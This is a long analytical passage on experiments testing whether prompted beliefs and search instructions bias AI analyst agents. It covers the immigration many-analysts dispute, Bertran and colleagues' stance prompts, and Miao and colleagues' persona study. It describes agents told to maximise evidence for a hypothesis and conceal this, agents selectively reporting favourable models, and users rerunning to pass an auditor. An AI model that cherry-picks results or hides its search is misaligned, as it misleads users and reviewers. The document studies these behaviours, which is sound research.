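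No single choice separated the two sides, but particular combinations did. The share of models that used all available countries, for example, was almost the same for anti-immigration teams (24%) and pro-immigration teams (25%), compared with 47% for moderate teams. The dependence on combinations makes the 68% less secure, because only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest expected AMEs. The "expected" value for those combinations is therefore the average of what these teams found, and anything else that lowered their estimates would also count as an effect of the five choices.

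Four or five other participants rated each model from a description that left out the results, and neither side knew the other's identity. Moderate teams scored highest and pro-immigration teams lowest. After adjustment for skill, experience and discipline, anti-immigration teams scored 0.44 standard deviations below moderate ones and pro-immigration teams 0.65 below. Borjas and Breznau suggest that reviewers may have preferred conventional models, which tended to reproduce the original null result. An unusual model can be closer to the truth, so a low rating does not show that politics made the work worse.

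The researchers had also said whether they believed the hypothesis. This belief had a correlation of only −0.08 with their attitude to immigration policy, and adding it to the regression hardly changed the ideology gap. The belief had no significant effect on the average estimate, and prior belief also failed to predict the soccer teams' results. The disputed claim is therefore about researchers' policy preferences. It does not support the idea that analysts find what they expect, which is the closer human parallel to a prompt calling a hypothesis plausible.

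Borjas and Breznau call their evidence exploratory because the original experiment was not designed to test for ideological bias. It included only nine anti-immigration teams, and some researchers may have concealed restrictive views on immigration because the organisers would see their answers. The data also do not record the models that teams tried and discarded, so it is unclear whether a team searched until the result suited it or stopped at the first result that made a persuasive story.

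To test robustness, they ran 883 versions of their own analysis with different outcomes, controls, weights and measures of ideology. The effect was significant at the 10% level in 88% of them. According to PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results*, this check persuaded Breznau, who had doubted the correlation at first.

### The reanalysis and the reply

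In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the published numbers but concluded that the effect was an artefact of three modelling decisions. The most serious, which they call a coding error, effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradict the ideology hypothesis. When they corrected it, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

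The problem arises from the controls for discipline. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a commentary that quotes the reanalysis at length, explains that the coding made some teams the only one in their category. Because the controls are fixed effects, the intercept for such a category absorbs the team's average, and the team adds nothing to the comparison between pro- and anti-immigration teams. The team's models remain in the dataset and in the reported total of 1,253, so a reader who sees only that total would not notice the loss.

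Their other two objections are that Borjas and Breznau constructed the outcome and weighted the models differently from the 2022 study. Using the 2022 specification, Auspurg and Brüderl found an effect indistinguishable from zero.

Auspurg and Brüderl also question why the effect appears only after adjustment for discipline. Borjas and Breznau report in their supplementary materials that the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams is 0.05 without controls, which is not significant (standard error 0.03). Controlling for discipline alone raises it to 0.10. This pattern, called suppression, can be real if, for instance, disciplines with more pro-immigration researchers also favour methods that give more negative estimates, so that the two tendencies cancel in the raw data. Borjas and Breznau argue that disciplines differ in both methods and politics, which is a reason to control for them.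 Auspurg and Brüderl reply that this does not explain why the control should reveal a hidden effect, and that suppression often signals a badly specified model.

Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 models of their own. The effect was significant in only three of them, the published model and two close variants. This result is not directly comparable with the 88% that Borjas and Breznau reported, because the two sets of models vary different choices and Borjas and Breznau used a looser threshold for significance. The models in each set also reuse the same 71 teams, so their results are not independent confirmations, even when hundreds of them agree.

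Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that the claim of a coding error is false and that the critics present no new evidence that warrants a correction. In a version posted on the preprint server MetaArXiv, Breznau and Borjas (2026), they add that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found none of them robust, which they say suggests that the critics are themselves biased. This argument has no bearing on whether four teams dropped out of the comparison, though it may raise a fair question about the critics' record.

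One check in the original supplement supports Borjas and Breznau. When they classified teams only by the lead author's discipline, the gap was still significant, at 0.068 with a standard error of 0.028. With these broader categories, fewer teams should be the only one in their category. However, the check keeps the disputed outcome and weights. Another check used 28 categories for 71 teams, which probably leaves more teams alone in a category, so it is little help in assessing the objection.

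In the reanalysis, the data are compatible with anything from no effect of ideology to a large one. Without controls, the gap is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.03, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.11. That interval includes both zero and the published 0.085. Nine anti-immigration teams are too few to distinguish between these two values, and the published result depends on contested choices.

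### Why this is a weak yardstick for agents

The human teams' political views were not randomly assigned. Pro-immigration teams scored more than half a standard deviation higher on statistical skill than anti-immigration teams, and skill was associated with the estimates. Borjas and Breznau could adjust for skill and discipline because the organisers had measured them, but researchers with different politics may also differ in ways the organisers did not measure. Much of the dispute is about which adjustments to make.

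An experimenter can randomly assign prompts to runs of the same model, with the same data and tools. The difference in average results then estimates the effect of the prompt without controls for discipline or skill, and more runs can make the estimate more precise. But the prompt is a piece of text, so an agent's response to "you favour open immigration" can't establish whether a researcher's convictions bias real research.

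Papers on agents have nevertheless treated the human effect as established. Alizadeh and colleagues contrast their agents with "biased human analysts", and in November 2026 Gunsilius and colleagues described a strong correlation between the human teams' results and their stance on immigration. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, compare agents with a human gap of 0.028, taken from 42 teams with a stated position on immigration. Borjas and Breznau's adjusted gap is three times as large. An agent gap of 0.020 would be about 70% of the 0.028 gap but less than a quarter of the adjusted gap. If the true human effect is zero, the percentage has no meaning.

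It is also unclear which result a pro-immigration analyst would want. Borjas and Breznau treat higher support for welfare programmes as a sign of social cohesion, and therefore as a favourable result for immigration. But a reader commenting on *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for such programmes. A prompt that states only a view on immigration leaves this open, while one that says immigration strengthens or weakens support for welfare specifies whether the agent's assigned belief predicts a positive or negative effect.

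## Five prompted stances on three datasets

Bertran and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by writing prompts about the hypothesis itself. They ran analyst agents 4,946 times, using three datasets, four language models and five stances. For a given dataset and model, only the prompt differed.

Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, come from Anthropic, and the other two, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3 Coder 480B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. All four date from 2025. The temperature was set to 1.0 to add variety to the analyses. Another model, the auditor, then judged whether each analysis was valid.

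### Three questions with fixed estimands

Every agent received a fixed estimand and had to report an estimate of it with a 95% confidence interval, the p-value of a one-sided test and a verdict. Agents therefore could not disagree because they had chosen different quantities to estimate or different directions for the test.

The first task was the soccer question. The data and published findings are well known, so the answer may have been in a model's training data. In pilot runs, some agents repeated the published findings instead of analysing the file, and others invented their results.

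The second dataset comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts predicted savings of nearly 40%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

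Becker and colleagues estimated the slowdown with the regression

log Tᵢ = α + β AIᵢ + δ log Fᵢ + εᵢ,

where Tᵢ is the time that task i took and AIᵢ is 1 if the programmer could use AI. Fᵢ is the programmer's forecast, made before the coin flip, of how long the task would take without AI. The ratio of times with and without AI is e^β, after adjustment for the forecast. The agents' estimand was similar. They had to estimate the ratio of geometric means, which is the exponential of the difference in average log time, while comparing tasks by the same programmer. Their outcome was only the time before other programmers reviewed the code, whereas Becker and colleagues also counted later revisions.

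The slowdown is a good test case because its direction is stable but its statistical significance is fragile. A simple ratio of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, which is inflated because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues got 14% and 23% under two extreme assumptions about missing revision times. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval for the main estimate as 2% to 39%. On the log scale, that puts the estimate about 2.2 standard errors from zero, so a standard error roughly an eighth larger would have made the interval include zero. METR's newer data point towards a speed-up, but they are unreliable because many programmers no longer want to work without AI. The agents' hypothesis concerned only the original data.

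Bertran and colleagues asked whether AI assistance increases completion time. An agent that relied on the general expectation that AI saves time would lean against this hypothesis, while one that knew the published result would lean towards it. They thought the agents were unlikely to know the result because the trial was so recent.

The third dataset combines surveys by the American National Election Studies from 1948 to 2020. The hypothesis is that people who watch more national television news have policy positions that more closely match their symbolic ideology, the liberal or conservative label they give themselves. The outcome measures the mismatch between the two, so a negative coefficient supports the hypothesis. News viewing and mismatch are measured in standard deviations. Models are unlikely to have seen an answer to this question. Of the three datasets, this one leaves the agent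 the most to decide, including how to build the variables, whether to use survey weights and how to combine election years.

### The wording of the stances

The five prompts can each be described in a sentence:

- The neutral prompt casts the agent as an expert statistician, asks for a rigorous and reproducible report, and forbids invented results.
- The sceptical belief prompt adds that the agent suspects the hypothesis is false and should expect to disconfirm it unless the data overwhelmingly show otherwise.
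- The enthusiastic belief prompt adds that the agent is already convinced of the hypothesis, and that the analysis is the last piece of evidence the user needs for a paper in a leading journal.
- The milder search instruction presents the work as a stress test and asks for the strongest defensible evidence in favour of the hypothesis.
- The stronger search instruction makes maximising that evidence the main goal, by any means, and tells the agent not to mention this in its report.

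The belief prompts add text to the neutral prompt, but the search instructions replace it. Each search instruction therefore differs from the neutral prompt in many details of wording.

The milder search instruction is also less mild than the paper's summary, which describes a search within conventional practices. It requires an exhaustive search with no correction for the number of tests, and it discourages robustness checks that would weaken the case. But it also requires the agent to state in the report that the analysis was exploratory and aimed at the most supportive specification, so a careful reader could discount the result. The stronger instruction removes much of that protection.

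### Support rates and p-values

For all four models on all three datasets, the support rate was higher under the stronger search instruction than under the sceptical prompt. The gap was smallest on the election surveys, at 34 percentage points, and largest on the coding trial, at 66. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the size of the gap depends on how strong the effect is in each dataset. The coding result fits that explanation, since small changes in the analysis are enough to move it across the significance threshold.

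The 34-point and 66-point figures both compare the two ends of the scale. If the sceptical prompt lowers support below the neutral level, adding a search instruction to an otherwise neutral request changes support by less than these amounts.

The gap between the sceptical and enthusiastic belief prompts was modest by comparison. Bertran and colleagues liken this to the human studies, in which analysts' prior beliefs had little association with their results. Chance makes a modest gap hard to measure, however. The paper reports about 30 valid runs for each combination of dataset, model and stance. If the true support rate is 50%, the standard error of a rate based on 30 runs is

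√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.09,

or 9 percentage points. The difference between two stances then has a standard error of about 13 points for one model, and between 6 and 7 points for all four models together. A 34-point gap across the four models is far too large to be chance, but a ten-point gap between the belief prompts on one dataset could be. The paper's total of 3,303 valid runs implies an average of 55 per combination, which would reduce these standard errors by about a quarter.

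Under the same stance, support rates also differed between models, substantially on the soccer data and the coding trial and less on the election surveys. Switching models may therefore change the verdict even if the prompt stays the same. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, found a similar pattern without giving their agents any stance. They had 150 agents, running on two Claude models, test six hypotheses about trading in an American stock fund, and each model favoured particular measures. On one hypothesis, the choice between measuring trading volume in dollars and in shares explained 95% of the variation in the estimates.

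The p-values changed along with the verdicts. Bertran and colleagues plotted each stance's p-values from smallest to largest, and the search instructions produced the lowest curves. The agents' verdict rule was loose enough that a stance could have changed the verdicts without changing the analyses, but the lower p-values show that the search instructions changed the analyses too.

All the runs on a question used the same sample, so differences between the curves of sorted p-values come from the agents' choices, and the curves are not evidence that the effects are real. If each run had used a fresh sample and there were no effect, the sorted p-values from a valid test would rise in a roughly straight line from 0 to 1, and a curve far below that line would suggest a real effect.

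### Which analytic choices changed

Much of the variation in specifications would have occurred without any stance. Bertran and colleagues show this variation in specification curves, which plot the estimates from many specifications in order of size, with the choices behind each one underneath. On the election surveys, the estimates from valid runs ranged from negative to positive, and the agents differed in the number of control variables, the regression method, the standard errors and the election years they combined. On the coding trial, they differed in weighting, control variables and model complexity. On the soccer data, some used a linear model for the probability of a red card and others a logistic regression, and they also differed in how they clustered standard errors and handled the rarity of red cards.

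Some of these choices changed with the stance, and a different choice stood out on each dataset. On the election surveys, agents with the sceptical prompt mostly used survey-weighted regressions, which gave more cautious results. Agents with the stronger search instruction favoured unweighted regressions with simpler specifications.

The case for weights is good but not conclusive. The surveys do not represent every group in proportion, and the hypothesis is about people in general, which usually calls for weighting. But the estimand was an "OLS coefficient", and OLS (ordinary least squares) is the unweighted method, so an agent that left out the weights could say it had followed the task exactly. Such a brief definition of the estimand evidently leaves some of the specification open, including the standardisation, because the standard deviation of news viewing within one election year differs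 from that across all years.

On the soccer data, sceptical agents often clustered standard errors by player, while agents with the stronger search instruction used less conservative methods. A correct analysis should at least account for the repeated players, because each player appears with many referees and has the same skin tone every time. Analysts had to account for towns in the training-centre example for the same reason.

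On the coding trial, the difference was that agents with the stronger search instruction removed outliers much more often. Bertran and colleagues note that this can inflate an effect on completion times by discarding the tasks that dilute it. A few programming tasks take far longer than the rest, so a rule based on distance from the average mostly removes long tasks. If more of those were done without AI, the average without AI falls and the slowdown looks larger. The log scale already reduces the influence of very long tasks, which weakens the case for removing them. But zero has no logarithm, so an agent that finds a recorded time of zero must drop the task, change the value or use another model.

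An agent that clusters by player because it doubts the hypothesis has made a better choice than one that ignores the clustering. Part of the gap between the sceptical prompt and the search instructions therefore reflects better analysis rather than opposite biases, and the neutral prompt is not necessarily the most accurate. A fair test of accuracy needs data for which the right answer is known.

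### The auditor and its exclusions

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to act as a critical reviewer for a leading journal. It read the full transcript of each run, including code and output, so it could check whether the numbers in the report came from real calculations. It then gave an overall verdict, from "compliant" to "noncompliant", and a score from 0 to 10 on each of several criteria.

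The paper mentions 13 criteria, but its appendix lists 12. Four cover the core of the analysis: whether it targets the right estimand, builds the variables correctly, uses methods that suit the data and uses standard errors that fit the study design. Others cover measures of uncertainty, checks of the model's assumptions, robustness checks and whether the verdict follows from the estimate. The rest assess whether the report is complete, clear, reproducible and comparable with the other reports.

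About a third of all runs failed. The table gives the percentage that Bertran and colleagues excluded under each stance.

| Model | Sceptical | Neutral | Enthusiastic | Milder search | Stronger search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
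| All models | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

The belief prompts made almost no difference to the exclusion rate, but the search instructions more than doubled it. Miao and colleagues also found no significant difference in how often agents with opposite beliefs passed an AI review, although their reviewer saw only a summary of each specification. In both experiments, this kind of review did little to reveal that a belief prompt had influenced an analysis.

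The higher exclusion rates under the search instructions result partly from the study's design. Those instructions discouraged robustness checks that could challenge the result and favoured methods with narrower intervals. The auditor rewarded those robustness checks and looked for standard errors that account for clustering and survey weights, so an agent that followed its instructions closely would lose points. The auditor also looked for a two-sided p-value, although the task given to every agent called for a one-sided one.

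Sonnet was both the auditor and one of the analysts. Under the neutral prompt, it excluded 5% of its own runs, compared with 19% to 29% of the other models' runs. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, or it may have favoured work that resembled its own. It rejected nearly half of its own runs under the stronger search instruction, so it was not simply lenient towards itself. An auditor from another company, or human ratings, would help to separate the two explanations. Bertran and colleagues leave open how to evaluate and improve such auditors.

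An auditor can also judge each analysis accurately and still do little to reduce the variation between them. Gao and Xiao had their agents revise their reports after written reviews by AI, and the estimates remained almost as far apart as before. A reviewer can object to a wrong standard error, but it has less reason to reject a sound measure just because another sound measure would have given a different answer.

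### Comparing the runs that passed

The gap between stances shrank but did not close when Bertran and colleagues removed the runs that had failed the audit. They conclude that a prompt can steer the results even among sound analyses. This is true in the sense that a collection of approved reports will look different under different prompts. But the auditor removed far more runs under some stances than others, so it is harder to say how much the prompt changed any given type of analysis.

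Under the sceptical prompt 79% of runs passed, and under the stronger search instruction 43% did. If every run able to pass under the search instruction would also have passed under the sceptical prompt, then only 43/79, or 54%, of the passing sceptical runs match the passing search runs, and there is no way to tell which ones they are.

Suppose that, among runs that passed, the support rate was 20% under the sceptical prompt and 80% under the search instruction, an apparent effect of 60 points. If all of the supported sceptical runs are among the matching 54%, the support rate in that group is 20/54, or 37%, and the real effect on comparable runs is 43 points. If none of them are, the effect is 80 points. But if the support rates were 50% and 84%, a gap of 34 points, the real effect could be anywhere from −8 to 76 points. Unequal exclusion on this scale could therefore produce the 34-point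 gap by itself, but not the 60-point gap.

Exclusion can also change the mix of models. Only 16% of Qwen3 Coder's runs remained under the stronger search instruction, compared with 68% of Haiku's. If an analyst pools the remaining runs with equal weight, models with more remaining runs will have more influence on the result, and some of the difference between stances could come from the different mix of models. Comparing stances within each model avoids this problem, and support rates still rose from the sceptical prompt to the stronger search instruction in that comparison.

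The comparison of all runs has neither problem, because it keeps every run in the condition it belonged to. It measures something different, namely how much the prompt changes the verdict when nobody checks the work. That is the relevant figure for someone who uses an agent without an auditor.

Auditing also offers limited protection against a user who wants a particular answer. If the auditor excludes 57% of runs, such a user needs an average of 1/0.43, or about 2.3, runs to get one that passes. Even with Qwen3 Coder, the model that failed most often, about six runs are enough. Each run can take no more than an hour and needs no human work, so an auditor that rejects most biased analyses adds little time or effort to getting one through.

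### Obedience and unequal beliefs

Besides stating a goal, the search instructions list methods that tend to favour the hypothesis, including one-sided tests, narrower standard errors and the removal of extreme values. They also tell the agent to present the most supportive defensible specification as its main result. The rise in support under these prompts therefore partly measures how well the models follow instructions.

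Miao and colleagues describe this result as agents being "jailbroken" into inflating estimates, and contrast it with the modest effect of framing alone. The contrast is fair, but "jailbroken" suggests that the prompts overcame resistance. The milder instruction includes an innocent reason for the search, to find out how strong a case the data can support, and requires full disclosure, so an agent that complies has not obviously done anything wrong. The stronger instruction is a better test of resistance because it requires concealment.

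Obedience does not explain all of the agents' choices, however. The search instructions never mention survey weights, but agents given the stronger one favoured unweighted regressions on the election surveys. They seem to have found their own way to serve the prompt's goal, although simpler specifications may just have been easier to run in large numbers. The experiment did not include an instruction that stated the goal without naming methods, which would show how far agents go by themselves. It also did not include an instruction to find evidence against the hypothesis, which would show whether agents search equally hard in that direction. Its largest gaps therefore compare agents told to search for support with agents given only a belief that the hypothesis is false.

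The two belief prompts also differ in more than the belief they assign. The enthusiastic one mentions a paper that depends on the result, which gives the user a stake in the answer. Any shift it causes could therefore come from the assigned belief or from sycophancy towards a user who wants to publish. The same prompt also reminds the agent to follow sound practice and to be open about the strength of the evidence, which may have offset some of the pressure.

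The sceptical prompt tells the agent to test every claim harshly and to support one only if the data "overwhelmingly compel" it to. It doesn't mention a paper or a reward. Under a loose verdict rule, an agent could obey without changing its analysis, by calling a borderline estimate it would otherwise have accepted "not supported". The modest gap between the two prompts thus combines a difference in belief with a publication incentive on one side and a stricter standard of proof on the other. To isolate the effect of belief, the two prompts would have to give the same instructions and differ only in what the agent believes.

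## Opposed beliefs and the choice of one model from a hundred

Miao and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of belief in an experiment published in July 2026. They gave agents opposite opinions on a scientific question but otherwise the same instructions. Each agent then had to fit a hundred statistical models and name one as its result. The agents saved every model, so we can see at what stage the belief began to affect the analysis.

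### Four questions, two opposed scientists

The experiment covers one question each from political science, public health, psychology and biology.

| Question | Data | Opposed personas |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration and support for welfare | ISSP surveys, 1985 to 2016, about 152,000 respondents | For tougher or more relaxed immigration laws |
| Coffee and health | American health and nutrition surveys of adults, 2013 to 2023 | Against or in favour of coffee |
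| Social media and teenage mental health | Surveys of about 51,000 American high-school students, 2019, 2021 and 2023 | Believes or doubts that social media does harm |
| Gut bacteria and body mass index | 5,912 participants in the American Gut Project | Believes or doubts that the two are linked |

A persona is a short paragraph telling the agent that it is a scientist with a definite opinion. The anti-immigration scientist wants much tougher laws and thinks existing evidence shows that immigration undermines support for redistribution. The pro-immigration scientist wants laws relaxed and thinks immigration leaves support for social programmes intact or even increases it. Each prompt gives the agent both a political view and an expected sign for the effect. Both prompts end with the same request to analyse the data rigorously, and neither asks for a particular result, so they count as belief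 prompts.

For each question, Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents per persona, or 160 runs in all. The agents used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each run had ten rounds, and in every round the agent fitted ten statistical models, varying the outcome, the measure of exposure, the statistical method, the sample, the time period, the construction of variables and the controls. From the second round on, it first explained what it would change and why. After the tenth round, it picked ten candidates from the hundred models, then chose one of them as its headline finding.

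Another agent running the same model checked the headline analysis and repaired its method of inference, such as the standard errors, where necessary. Codex, a coding agent from a different company, OpenAI, then used GPT-5.4 to review the repaired version and passed or failed it. The published results include only analyses that passed.

### The gap on the immigration question

The agents reported the average marginal effect, which here is the change in the probability of supporting government welfare when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The persona gap was 0.020, so the pro-immigration agents' headline effects averaged two percentage points higher than the anti-immigration agents'. Miao and colleagues put the corresponding gap among human teams at 0.028.

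The gap of 0.020 between the two personas' average headline results is large compared with the range of results the data allow. It is half the 0.040 spanned by the middle 95% of the agents' models that passed review. The agents evidently leaned towards their assigned beliefs but did not always choose the model most favourable to those beliefs, which would probably have produced a wider gap.

Miao and colleagues repeated the experiment on data with no real link between immigration and the survey answers. They shuffled the immigration figures at random among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey wave, and left the survey answers and other variables unchanged. The gap shrank to 0.008 but did not disappear. With so few combinations, a chance correlation of 0.1 in either direction is not unusual, and subsets of countries or years can produce larger ones. An agent that tries a hundred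 models will find some chance results that agree with its belief.

In both versions the two personas analysed identical data, so the prompt caused the whole gap each time, apart from chance variation between runs. Subtracting 0.008 from 0.020 therefore does not leave a response to real evidence. The real data gave the agents more scope to shift the estimate, because some choices there reliably push it up or down. The 0.008 gap comes from a single shuffled dataset, and another shuffle might have produced a larger or smaller one.

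The agents' gap was about 70% as large as the human teams' gap when measured by effect size. When measured by the Z statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, the agents' gap was more than nine times as large (5.7 compared with 0.6).

The agents' two figures are consistent with each other. The average 95% confidence interval in their models is 0.014 wide, which implies a standard error of about 0.0036, so the difference of 0.020 between the personas is five to six standard errors. That is enough for one persona to report a significantly negative effect while the other reports a significantly positive one. A gap of 0.6 standard errors rarely changes whether a result is significant.

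Some of the mismatch with the human figures may come from units. The human estimates are in standard deviations of support, while the agents' are in probabilities. Borjas and Breznau report that about 80% of respondents in the 2006 survey wave thought the government should be responsible for the programmes. A yes-or-no answer that 80% of people give has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. If that conversion applies, the human gap of 0.028 standard deviations is only 0.011 in probability, and the agents' gap is nearly twice that. Z statistics have no units, so they aren't affected.

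Two further reruns tested whether the gap depended on details of the set-up. In the first, Miao and colleagues replaced Claude Code with Codex and GPT-5.4. The gap appeared again on both the real and the shuffled data, so it is not unique to Anthropic's model. In the second, they fixed the estimand by requiring every agent to report the effect of the immigrant share on a composite of the welfare questions. This prevented the two personas from choosing different outcomes or measures of immigration, but a gap remained, so the agents must have produced it through their remaining choices, such as countries, survey waves, controls and method.

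On the other three questions, the reported effects also diverged in line with the assigned beliefs. The coffee personas disagreed about the direction of the effect, so Miao and colleagues compared signed estimates, as they did for immigration. The personas for social media and gut bacteria disagreed about whether there was an effect, so the researchers compared absolute values.

Absolute values are harder to interpret because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. If the true effect is zero and the estimates are normally distributed, the average absolute estimate is about 0.8 standard errors. A believer who preferred small, noisy subsamples would therefore report larger absolute effects than a sceptic, even without favouring either direction. Miao and colleagues also plotted the results as Z statistics, which largely removes this problem.

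### Exploration and selection

The saved models make it possible to follow the gap through the run. Let G₁ be the gap between the two personas' average estimates in round one, G₁₀ the gap in round ten, and G_final the gap between their headline findings. Then

G_final = G₁ + (G₁₀ − G₁) + (G_final − G₁₀).

Miao and colleagues call the second term exploration and the third selection. On the immigration question, G₁ was close to zero, meaning that agents with opposite beliefs got about the same average estimate from the ten models they first thought best addressed the question. The gap grew as the agents revised their models over the later rounds, and grew again when they picked a headline result.

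This is an example of the garden of forking paths. In round one, the agent has no results to show which choices lead to which answers. By round five it has forty, so when it keeps one measure of immigration and drops another, it is also choosing the likely sign of the estimate. An average of the first ten models alone would have shown almost no effect of belief.

The split between the two stages is approximate because the headline model can come from any round, but the selection term compares it only with the average for round ten. An agent that returned to a favourable model from round three would add to the selection term, even though it found that model by exploring.

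To see which choices moved the estimates, Miao and colleagues combined the models from both personas with those from 20 neutral agents. Of more than 6,000 models, 4,392 passed the review. The median estimate was −0.0017, very close to zero, with 71% of estimates negative and 29% positive. The data therefore slightly favour the anti-immigration persona's expectation, but a pro-immigration agent with a hundred models would usually have had plenty of positive results to choose from.

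The table shows how four choices were associated with the sign of the estimate, after adjusting for the other choices. The last column converts each odds ratio into the chance of a positive estimate for a model that would otherwise have a 50% chance of one.

| Choice | Odds ratio for a positive estimate | 95% confidence interval | Chance of a positive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration measured as flow | 5.3 | 2.8 to 10.1 | 84% |
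| All countries pooled | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.7 | 58% |
| Country fixed effects | 0.75 | 0.63 to 0.90 | 43% |
| Immigration measured as stock | 0.11 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 10% |

The choice of immigration measure mattered far more than the treatment of countries. Country fixed effects made a negative estimate somewhat more likely, but no single choice determined whether the estimate was positive or negative.

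The two personas made these choices at different rates. The odds of using a flow measure were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents (95% interval 1.1 to 4.4), while the odds of using a stock measure were 0.62 times as high (0.45 to 0.84). If anti-immigration agents had used stock in two-thirds of their models, for example, an odds ratio of 0.62 would mean that pro-immigration agents used it in 55%. That shift is moderate, but it fits a general pattern. Across all the choices that Miao and colleagues examined, pro-immigration agents tended to favour those associated with more positive estimates (rank correlation 0.72).

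Both measures are defensible. People may react differently to rapid arrivals than to a long-established population, which is why some human teams drew separate conclusions for the two. The agents had to describe every result as the effect of a one-point rise in the immigrant share, whichever measure they used. Net migration (flow) varies much less between countries than the immigrant share (stock) does, so a one-point change is far larger relative to that variation for flow than for stock. An agent that switches to flow can therefore change the size of its estimate as well as the question it is studying.

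Human teams with different politics differed in the same direction as the agents, but by less. In the data from Borjas and Breznau, anti-immigration teams used a stock measure in 58% of their models and pro-immigration teams in 50%. For flow, the shares were 41% and 44%. The odds ratios are about 0.72 for stock and 1.14 for flow, compared with 0.62 and 2.2 for the agents. The human ratios are very uncertain because there were so few anti-immigration teams.

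The analytic choices together predicted the sign of a model's estimate well. Miao and colleagues trained a classifier on descriptions of the models, without the estimates, and tested it on unseen models. Given one model with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, it ranked the positive one higher 92% of the time. The most useful information was the welfare outcome, the countries included, the measure of immigration, the controls and the statistical method. But the test held out individual models instead of whole runs. An agent's later models are often revisions of its earlier ones, so many of the test models probably had near-copies in the training data. The classifier might do worse on a new analyst's work.

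Belief also affected how agents interpreted their results. Miao and colleagues describe two agents with opposite personas that obtained the same negative coefficient. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent treated it as a sign of confounding, some other difference between countries that might explain why more immigration went with less support for welfare.

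The second agent's objection was reasonable, because confounding is a serious possibility when comparing countries. The bias lies in raising it only against unwelcome results, since an even-handed analyst would look just as hard for a confounder behind a positive coefficient. Country fixed effects, a standard remedy for stable differences between countries, tended to make the estimates on these data more negative. A pro-immigration agent that acted on its objection by adding them would, on average, have moved further from the answer it expected.

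### What the reviewers could see

The AI reviewer passed 86% of the final reports. Miao and colleagues also took ten reports from each of the four questions and had three people with doctoral-level statistical training judge each one. At least two of the three judges passed 31 of the 40 reports (78%), with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

Both figures describe analyses that another agent had already checked and, where necessary, repaired, so they don't show how often the original agents did sound work unaided. The standard was also deliberately lenient. A report passed if a competent researcher could defend the analysis as one reasonable way to answer the question, even if the reviewer would have chosen a different one. It failed only if an error made the estimate untrustworthy.

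The human experts agreed only weakly with each other, which makes the majority verdict less informative than it sounds. Suppose that three reviewers judge at random and each passes 70% of reports. At least two of them will pass a given report with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784,

which is almost exactly the observed rate. The experts were presumably not guessing, and measures of agreement that correct for chance tend to be low whenever most verdicts are the same. Still, a 78% pass rate from a panel with weak agreement is poor evidence about which of the reports were sound.

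The reviewers also lacked the information that would have revealed selective reporting. They read a structured summary of one specification, which listed its outcome, measure of immigration, sample, controls, model and method of inference, but they did not see the other 99 models. One such summary describes a regression of support for government-provided jobs on the immigrant share, using 58,270 people in 35 countries from the 2006 and 2016 waves. Nothing in it is obviously wrong, but the dataset has five other welfare questions and three earlier waves, and a reader can't tell whether the agent left them out before or after seeing the results they would give.

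Another summary reports a model of the average answers in each country and wave, with fixed effects for both. The model uses 55 averages from 32 countries, so at least nine countries appear only once and, under country fixed effects, contribute nothing to the estimate. A careful reviewer could work this out from the numbers in the summary. But the summary leaves out the agent's search through other models, so no reviewer could judge from it whether the agent chose this model for its result.

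Miao and colleagues conclude that the main danger is selective reporting from many defensible analyses, more than flawed analysis. The pass rates support the claim that each report looks acceptable by itself, but they can't show that choosing it was acceptable. A statistical model that would have been a fair choice in a written plan becomes misleading when an agent picks it from a hundred for the sign of its estimate. Miao and colleagues propose to measure this selection with a statistic they call the m-value, which locates a reported result within the distribution of results from sound analyses.

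### Whether belief alone is enough

According to Miao and colleagues, different personas are enough to make agents report divergent conclusions. This is true within the experiment, because the two groups of agents differed only in their personas. But the prompts contain more than a belief, and some of the additional wording encourages the agent to act on that belief.

The pro-immigration prompt tells the agent to approach empirical analysis from its stated perspective and to trust its own judgment about which findings are most credible. An agent could reasonably take this as permission to prefer results that fit its view. Each round then begins with an instruction to recall that perspective. A researcher who favours immigration gets no such reminder before each batch of regressions, nor does a coding assistant whose user mentions an opinion once.

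The task instructions also require the agent to fit a hundred models. Most users don't ask for that many, and an agent left to itself might fit far fewer. The instructions also state that different sets of controls can change both the size and the sign of the main coefficient. The agent therefore has a view about the right answer, is repeatedly reminded of it, has a hundred chances to find a model that agrees with it, and must then choose one. The instructions don't explicitly ask for a favourable result, so the experiment falls somewhere between a plain belief prompt and an instruction to search for such a result.

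The other instructions could not produce a persona gap without opposite beliefs, because both groups received the same task and reminders. The beliefs determine the direction of the gap, but the other instructions may determine much of its size. In round one, after each agent had read its belief and one reminder, the two groups' average estimates hardly differed. Stating a belief was evidently not enough to change the agents' first idea of a good analysis.

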